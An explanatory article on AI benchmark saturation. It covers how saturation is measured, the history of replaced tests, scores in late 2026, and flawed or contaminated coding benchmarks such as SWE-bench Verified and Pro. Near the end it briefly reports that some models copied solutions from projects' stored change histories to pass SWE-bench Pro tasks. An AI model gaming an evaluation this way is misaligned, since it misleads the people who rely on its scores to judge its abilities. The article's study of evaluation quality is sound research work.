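# AI benchmark saturation and the case for funding benchmarks outside AI labs

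## What is an AI benchmark, and when is it saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare AI models or to judge what a single model can do, much as schools use standardized tests. Benchmarks have long had a strong influence on AI research, and *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes two that changed its course. In 1987, the most advanced AI of the day did no better than crude statistical methods on a speech-recognition test from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the result helped cause a long period of low interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network beat all its rivals at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, and the current AI boom began.

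Most new benchmarks test large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that develop these models, known as labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), report benchmark scores when they release a new model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 of these release reports from 2022 to 2025. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top and too close together to tell which is better. Many of these benchmarks are now saturated, which leaves labs, governments and the public with fewer ways to know what a new model can do.

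### The parts of a benchmark

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). In one high-school mathematics question, the test-taker must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and choose from 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because the list includes both ends.

The task here is the question with its four options, and the answer key is one letter. To test a model, the researchers showed it up to five solved examples before the question, then took whichever letter from A to D the model rated most probable as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

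Tasks for agents have the same parts, but they are more elaborate. An agent is a model that works in steps, for instance by typing commands, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Terminal-Bench, a widely used agent benchmark, has 89 tasks such as compiling code, configuring a system or finding a fault in a program. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists what each task contains: a written instruction, an isolated computer, a set of automatic tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution. The model issues commands until it judges the work complete, and then the hidden tests run. In the evaluation that *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes, a task counted as solved only if it passed every test, with no partial credit, and the score was the share of the 89 tasks solved.

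A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. For a multiple-choice question, the harness is little more than the wording of the prompt, though even that moves MMLU scores by 4 to 5 percentage points, as Wang, Ma and colleagues found when they tried 24 wordings for *MMLU-Pro* (2024). For an agent, the harness can decide the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old messages instead, the score of its model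 GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

### Three uses

People put these scores to three uses, which make different demands on a test.

The most familiar use of a benchmark is to rank models, which helps buyers choose one and labs advertise theirs. Only the gaps between models matter for a ranking, so it stops working when they become smaller than the noise in the scores. The gaps have become narrow on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes rather than against an answer key. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other, at ratings of around 1,500.

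Researchers also use benchmarks to track progress over years, which requires a scale that can measure both old and new models. The best-known one comes from the research group METR, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this time rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to an estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

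The third use is to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Labs publish policies, called safety frameworks, that tie stronger safeguards to such findings. These judgments depend on whether a model has reached a certain level, not on its rank, since two models can tie and both be harmless or both be dangerous. The level usually comes from a comparison with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore calls on labs to state how many people took the comparison test, their qualifications and how the lab recruited them.

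### What counts as saturation

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most people now use its 198-question "Diamond" subset. On September 1, 2026, the top three models on *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so first and third place are about a question and a half apart. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests, puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at roughly 2 to 3 points, which is larger than that gap, so the order of the top three is not meaningful.

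Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's ceiling, the highest score it can give. GPQA Diamond meets both conditions. They also turn the definition into a numerical index. If the top models are tied but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark is in *stagnation*. For example, if the five best models all score about 40%, they may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy to separate them or have other faults. A new kind of model may break the tie and make the test useful again. In practice, saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of either their noise or their ceiling.

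The *headroom* is the distance from the best current score to that ceiling. The ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are flawed. If the answer key is wrong, for example, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Experts who reviewed the MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues wanted to reuse found 350 with a wrong answer in the key and 385 that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as a missing picture.

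Saturation is a separate milestone from matching human performance, though many people equate the two. A *human baseline*, the score of people on the same tasks, depends heavily on which people took the test. On MMLU, untrained crowdworkers got 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 89.8% for experts, partly by educated guess. GPT-3 had therefore beaten one human baseline by 2020, when it was close to guessing in several subjects and more than half the scale still lay above its score. For GLUE, an early language test, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers, showed them 20 examples of each task and took the majority vote of five workers on each item. The workers scored 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative figure. On one of the nine tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 4.9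 points higher than the crowdworkers.

Scores can keep rising after a system passes even a good human baseline. When Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) came out, the best system in a contest on questions about images had scored 84.3%, compared with about 80% for people, which left more than 15 points for further improvement. Some tasks have no natural maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of making numerical programs run faster. There may be a human record, but a model that beats it can keep improving, and the test can still distinguish between models.

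Whether saturation is bad news depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, GPT-3 correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on when given the start of a sentence about the order of operations in arithmetic, but answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2. It could therefore have passed a test that covered only the rule without being able to apply it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify their claim to have done so.

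*Contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, also undermines validity. A model trained on text that includes the question about the list from 25 to 100 and its answer, 76, can answer correctly without counting.

If the test was valid, though, saturation is good news because the models can do the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, and researchers can move on to something harder. But Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can stand for "general" language understanding or vision. A full score on short reading exercises is decent evidence that a model can do those exercises, but not that it understands language in general. Saturation is not good news on tests of dangerous abilities, because it means models have the abilities people feared. OpenAI's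 September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and a score of 100% doesn't show how much further the ability goes.

### A line of replaced tests

Researchers have usually responded to a saturated benchmark by building a harder one. In April 2018 Wang, Singh and colleagues published *GLUE*, which became the standard test of whether a model could handle English sentences. It was saturated within about fifteen months. The average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 88.4 by early July 2019, above the crowdworkers' 87.1.

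GLUE's successor was ready by then. For *SuperGLUE* (2019), Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose eight tasks that were beyond the systems of the day but that most college-educated English speakers could do. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a Microsoft model scored 89.9 on December 29, 2020, nineteen months after the benchmark's release, compared with 89.8 for humans. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that this was only an average, and people were still ahead on some tasks, such as telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

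MMLU, released in September 2020, was meant to test knowledge that people have to study for, rather than such everyday language skills. Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to remain a goal for a long time. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and the leading models of early and mid-2024 still scored 86% to 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected that flawed questions had lowered the highest achievable score and that the models had reached it. They may have been only partly right. Tech Jacks Solutions, which is not a strong source, has since put the top MMLU scores near 92%. If that is accurate, the models of 2024 still had a few points to gain, and the plateau was partly due to a lack of progress.

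MMLU-Pro, a replacement for MMLU, came out in June 2024. It dropped 5,886 MMLU questions that most of eight weaker models could answer, added harder ones, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The best model, GPT-4o, dropped to 72.6%. More usefully, its lead over the older GPT-4 Turbo grew from 1 point on MMLU to 9 on MMLU-Pro, so the test could separate models again. By 2026 the top scores were around 90%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

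GPQA, released in late 2023, took longer to saturate than most benchmarks. Its writers wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the web. Skilled people from other fields scored only 34% after half an hour or more online, while experts in the right field scored 65%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond subset at release. In May 2026 Epoch AI called GPQA clearly saturated, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

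These older tests still appear in comparisons, but they can't show much about the best models of late 2026. Newer and much harder tests are also approaching saturation, some of them faster. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same test with the organizers' standard harness, and it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test.

Benchmark scores now present two separate problems. Many tests are too easy. On GPQA Diamond, the top twenty models on the Vals AI list score within four points of each other. Other tests have scores that are hard to interpret, however difficult the tasks are. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model, at the same reasoning effort, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% with one built around OpenAI's own memory features. Harder questions would not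 settle whether to use the lower score, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, or the higher one, which leaves almost none.

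## How many benchmarks are saturated, and what predicts it?

Two studies found that about half of the benchmarks they examined were saturated. Akhtar and colleagues counted 29 of 60, and *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counted 27 of 52. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because the first study looked for ties among the best models and the second looked for scores of 80% or more. The first count also depends heavily on how noise is estimated. It falls from 29 to 14 or fewer under the textbook formula, which counts every question in a test in full.

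### Choosing the 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks in labs' release reports. A search for highly cited papers added only two more. They kept a benchmark from the release reports only if at least five reports used it. They also required public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a leaderboard with several recent models, and excluded tests that involve images. They then added some tests of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones, so that they could compare groups.

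The 60 benchmarks include GLUE, MMLU, GPQA and Terminal-Bench, and range in age from 1 to 114 months. For each one, a team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores along with properties such as size, answer format, who wrote the questions and any known faults.

The list therefore covers tests that labs like to use and isn't a random sample. It's hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the count of saturated tests. The five-report rule favors older tests, which have had longer to saturate. But the study also left out tests with outdated leaderboards, and leaderboards often stop adding new models once a test is saturated.

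### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅, with the noise in those scores. Both scores are fractions, and n is the number of questions. The calculation has four steps.

The noise (standard error) in a single score s is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / m )

where m is the effective number of questions. In the textbook formula m equals n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20.

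The noise in the gap between the two models combines both errors:

SE(gap) = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Dividing the gap by its noise gives the normalized score range:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the two models tie exactly, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. The 29 benchmarks with an S of 0.7 or more count as saturated, and 14 of them are in the very high band.

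Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%. The two terms s(1 − s) are 0.0475 and 0.0651, which add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives 0.075, so the noise in the gap is 7.5 percentage points. The actual gap is 2 points, so R, the ratio of the gap to the noise, is 0.27, and S is 0.93, which is very high. If all 400 questions count, the same scores on the same test give noise of 1.7 points, an R of 1.19 and an S of 0.24, which is low.

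### How much the count depends on the noise estimate

Switching from the default to the textbook formula raises S to the power √n. S therefore falls on every test without an exact tie, and for a given starting value, it falls more on larger tests. Any benchmark in the "high" band with at least a dozen questions falls below 0.7. The smallest tests in the study have a few dozen, so all 15 benchmarks in that band would drop out of the saturated group. That would leave at most the 14 in the top band, or 23% of the sample.

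Akhtar and colleagues give details for five benchmarks. The last column below applies their formula with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S, default | S, every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions, regularly replaced) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
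| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The paper includes a sensitivity check, which compares the default with three alternatives:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same band |
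|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Number of questions ignored (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Every question counted (m = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Although the order of the benchmarks is stable, only 11 of the 60 stay in the same band when every question counts. Akhtar and colleagues say most changes are between neighboring bands, but this is true of only two of the five examples above. They don't report how many benchmarks would count as saturated under the other settings.

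Neither noise estimate is clearly right. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the tests range up to several hundred thousand questions, and the largest would almost never look saturated under the textbook formula. That practical reason doesn't make the square root a good estimate of the noise. For a score of 95% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, their square-root default gives a standard error of 5.8 points and the textbook formula gives 1.5. Epoch AI's own estimate for its GPQA scores, 2 to 3 points, is closer to the textbook figure.

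But the textbook formula leaves out some sources of noise, such as differences in how testers run a model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Two months later, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) gave 68.1% for the same model on the same test.

The cut-off of 0.7 also affects the result, but in the opposite direction. It requires the gap to be less than about 0.6 standard errors. Under the usual statistical test, which Akhtar and colleagues also use to define a tie, two models are indistinguishable until the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, where S is only about 0.02. With the default settings, the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam have an R of 1.23, so they count as tied under that test, although the paper describes the benchmark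 as still good at separating models. The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks by how closely their top models score than for estimating what share of benchmarks is saturated.

### Ties below the ceiling

The index measures only whether the best models are tied, not whether their scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. The 29 benchmarks therefore include both saturated and stagnated ones. LiveBench has one of the highest values of S in the study even though its best models scored only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, also interprets the result as a finding about ties, which can occur well below the top of the scale.

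The formula even gives the same gap between scores a higher S near the middle of the scale, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. In the 400-question example, scores of 95% and 93% gave an S of 0.93, while scores of 52% and 50% give 0.98. A test on which models get only about half the questions right can therefore look more saturated than one they have nearly mastered.

The difference matters when deciding which tests to replace, because stagnation can end. Akhtar and colleagues note that it did for ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles.

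### What goes with saturation

The study tested several beliefs about what keeps a benchmark useful. Its two most consistent predictors were age and the number of questions.

The age effect is modest. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average S was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, but the trend was not statistically significant. The figure for young benchmarks is arguably more important than the trend, since it means that over two-fifths of them had closely tied leaders within two years. The study can't show how quickly this happened because it measured each benchmark only once.

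Larger tests were less saturated, but some of this correlation comes from the formula for S, which includes the number of questions. With the default settings, scores of 95% and 93% give an S of 0.97 on a test with 100 questions and 0.70 on one with 10,000. The advice to write more questions is still sound, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with *private test sets*, whose questions the makers keep secret. The finding has drawn attention because many people see secrecy as the main defense against leaked answers, and the paper advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would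 have been weak evidence that secrecy does help, because if half of all benchmarks are saturated, a random group of four will contain no saturated ones about one time in sixteen.

Expert authorship looks more promising. At similar ages, expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. But the two groups differed a lot in age overall, and experts tend to write harder questions. The regression described below did not include difficulty at launch, so the advantage may come from difficulty rather than authorship. It may also be temporary. ARC-AGI was one of the paper's examples of an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation, but by September 2026, five leading models in OpenAI's comparison had scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

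Saturation did not differ meaningfully between the 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with free-form answers, and the two groups were similar in age. It also did not differ significantly between the 14 benchmarks built from templates, in which a program fills in names or numbers, and the other 46 (p = 0.10). English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but mostly because they were 16 months older on average.

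Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, including wrong answers and overlap with training data. Those 40 were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Flaws may let models reach similar scores by exploiting the same shortcuts, or people may have had more time to find the flaws in older benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case because it can create false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

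To separate these influences, they fitted a regression that predicted S from nine kinds of properties at once. Age and test size were again the most consistent predictors, while secrecy, answer format and templates did not reliably predict S. The model explained 88% of the variation in S, but with so many predictors and only 60 benchmarks, it may not fit new benchmarks as closely. Like the simpler comparisons, the regression shows only correlations, because nobody randomly assigned benchmarks to be secret or public, or expert-written or crowdsourced.

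### Counting scores above 80%

Deveci and Ataman used a much simpler rule, calling a benchmark saturated if any model had reached 80%. They applied it to the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by August 2025 on 52 benchmarks, including some with images and video. They found that 27 were saturated, mostly tests of reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. Programming and tool use were still comparatively hard.

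The rule needs no estimate of noise and, unlike the index of Akhtar and colleagues, requires a high score. But it ignores whether the test can still separate models. If five models scored 95%, 91%, 88%, 84% and 81% on a large test, they would be easy to rank, but the test would still count as saturated. LiveBench is saturated according to the index but not the rule, because its leaders were tied at about 79%, just below the 80% cut-off. The rule also ignores flawed questions, which lower the highest achievable score on some tests more than on others.

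Of the 25 benchmarks that no model had passed, 15 came out in 2025 and 8 in 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, were older video tests. Deveci and Ataman took this as a sign of rapid saturation and expected models to pass many of the remaining tests within one or two years. But the pattern partly reflects which tests labs choose to report. Labs pick up new tests because they are hard, and they tend to drop a test after doing well on it. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It also cautions that a lab may leave out a score for other reasons, such as cost or marketing.

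Some tests have lasted longer. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, was 65.0% in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, even though the models could use tools.

### Why the best scores converge

There are three likely causes, and they usually act together.

The simplest explanation for saturation is that models get better at the task. This clearly explains much of the saturation in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, and it also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240. That problem had no answer key, so memorized answers can't explain the result.

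The second cause is repeated optimization against a fixed benchmark. Developers compare training methods by their scores on it, keep the ones that score well and add training material that resembles the test. Over many rounds, scores can rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure, and contamination can add to this effect.

The cybersecurity test ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, seems to show both causes. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen information about these older flaws, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%. Prior exposure may explain part of the drop, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. But the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 5.5% on the new version, so much of the progress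 was real.

Akhtar and colleagues favor optimization as an explanation for the effect of age, but their data give this limited support. If optimization were the main cause, heavily used benchmarks should saturate faster than rarely used ones of the same age. After adjusting for age, S had a correlation of 0.22 with the number of citations, which was not significant (p = 0.12), and 0.05 with appearances in labs' reports. These are crude measures of use, and the sample is small. Still, if models were simply improving at everything, we would also expect an effect of age without a clear effect of use.

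The third cause is the limited resolution of the tests. Near the top of the scale, even large improvements produce small gaps. A model that halves its error rate from 4% to 2% gains only two points. By the textbook formula, it takes about 1,100 questions to distinguish a score of 95% from 93% at the 95% confidence level, and about 2,600 to distinguish 97% from 96%, but GPQA Diamond has only 198. The formula treats the two models' errors as independent. Models often fail on the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question can reduce the number needed, but published leaderboards rarely include those answers.

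The right fix depends on why a benchmark is saturated. More questions would fix poor resolution, and fresh questions would reduce the effect of past optimization. If models have mastered the task, only a harder task will help.

### Scores in autumn 2026

Models now score near the ceiling on several of the hardest tests but well below it on others, mostly those with long practical tasks, such as FrontierCode. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives a coding agent a real issue from an open-source project and grades the fix with hidden tests and a checklist written by the project's maintainers, which covers style and project conventions as well as correctness. The best score on the newer FrontierCode 2.0 reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 49.1%.

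The table gives the highest published scores from September to November 2026. A few may be out of date, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states some of the November results only as gains over earlier models. The figure for Agents' Last Exam is GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% plus the reported gain of 5.2 points, which is correct only if OpenAI scored both models in the same way.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score | Model and month | Source |
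|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near the ceiling** | | | | |
| ExploitBench | Attacks on known software flaws | 100% | GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | 98.5% | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, September | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96.0% | GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI |
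| **With headroom** | | | | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research on a computer | 74.6% | Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Hindustan Times |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Hindustan Times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 65.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, September | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in several steps | about 64.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | OpenAI |
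| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a computer | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon, November | Hindustan Times |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code fit to merge into a real project | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Attacks on recent software flaws | 39.0% | GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI |

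GPT-6.2 Astra has probably taken the Terminal-Bench-Science record. OpenAI reports that it scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which would put it at about 74% or 77%, depending on which of the older model's two published scores is used. Small leads on such tests also call for caution. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam compares scores on different numbers of tasks, 122 for one model and 113 for the other.

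The benchmarks in the lower half of the table may not have headroom for long. On AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September, and the record was 53.9% by November. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%. Some testers are already making their tests harder. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results on a hard subset of the physics test CritPt. Artificial Analysis' new robotics test is still a research preview, but the top two models have already scored 79 and 78, and the company is adding more difficult tasks.

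## Why can a score be unclear while there is still room to improve?

In November 2026 the best scores on FrontierCode 2.0 and AutomationBench were around 50%. That leaves models plenty of room to improve only if the tasks they fail are solvable. The scores are informative only if the models did the work honestly, under conditions that suit the comparison, and on tasks that represent the ability people care about. SWE-bench, one of the most widely used tests of AI programming, shows how easily these requirements can go unmet.

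### SWE-bench Verified: flawed tasks and remembered fixes

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the code change that resolved it. A model gets the report and the old code and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass all the hidden tests. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

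Many of these tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. The resulting test, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in labs' release reports. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

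OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that required details missing from the description. One task was to make a program that draws diagrams of code read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix failed if it used another name. In another 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one task described only one of three problems that a human programmer had fixed together, but its tests checked all three.

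The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, so flawed tasks are bound to be more common in that group. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have rejected correct fixes.

Even a 16.4% share of flawed tasks greatly reduces the room to improve. If no honest fix can pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest meaningful score is 418/500, or 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% then leaves 2.7 points of headroom instead of 19.1. If a fraction b of the tasks reject correct work, the ceiling is 1 − b, and a model with score s has solved s/(1 − b) of the sound tasks. Here that is 0.809/0.836, or about 97%.

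This calculation assumes that models fail every flawed task, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. This information seems to have come from Django's release notes, which were probably in the model's training data.

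Suppose a test has 500 tasks, of which 418 are sound, and a model solves 400 tasks. Its score is 80% whether or not the tasks it solved are sound. If all 400 are sound, it has solved 96% of the sound tasks and the test is nearly saturated. If 31 of them, worth 6.2 points, are flawed tasks that it passed from memory, it has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and there is still a fair amount left to measure.

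To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 could see the human fix and had 15 turns to draw out details, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. All three models had clearly seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a snippet of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix from a task's ID alone.

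GPT-5's questions could have leaked the answers they were meant to elicit, but OpenAI checked the strongest cases for this and reviewed the published ones by hand. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI published examples but no rate. It reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other labs to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro in the meantime. The same contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

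### SWE-bench Pro: broken tasks that models pass

Scale AI had built SWE-bench Pro to have longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and withdrew its recommendation after four and a half months, in the post *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The post, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

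The estimate comes from two reviews of tasks flagged by an automated filter, which compared each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. In the first review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, running the code where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the test. In the second, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and they counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the test may contain more broken tasks.

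The two main flaws in SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements, turned up again. OpenAI had based its February recommendation on a contamination check, which can't detect either flaw. Some descriptions were also misleading, and some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers picked insufficient testing as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents picked it in 4.1%.

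Tests that check too little raise scores, so the ceiling calculation fails. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best one scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those 587 passes came from broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and a model can also guess or remember what a strict test requires. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds another explanation, reporting that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories of past changes.

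If we accept the engineers' count, a score of 80.3% means the best model solved between 70% and 100% of the sound tasks. The low end assumes it passed all 249 broken tasks and only 338 of the 482 sound ones. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't narrow the range from the score alone.

According to OpenAI, the underlying problem is that both benchmarks take their tasks from the records of real projects. Programmers wrote those reports and tests for each other, often in the middle of a long discussion, and meant the tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. It also points out that AI models have made flaws much easier to find. That should help with old benchmarks as well as new ones, since an audit lets people keep the sound tasks from a test they would otherwise throw away.

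### Harnesses and model providers

Even when a benchmark's tasks are perfect, different testers get different scores for the same model. Epoch AI found that each step of running a test leaves room for choices or mistakes. For example, four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond use four different prompts. They also differ in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

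| What changed | Benchmark and model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, within the noise |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | up to 11% |
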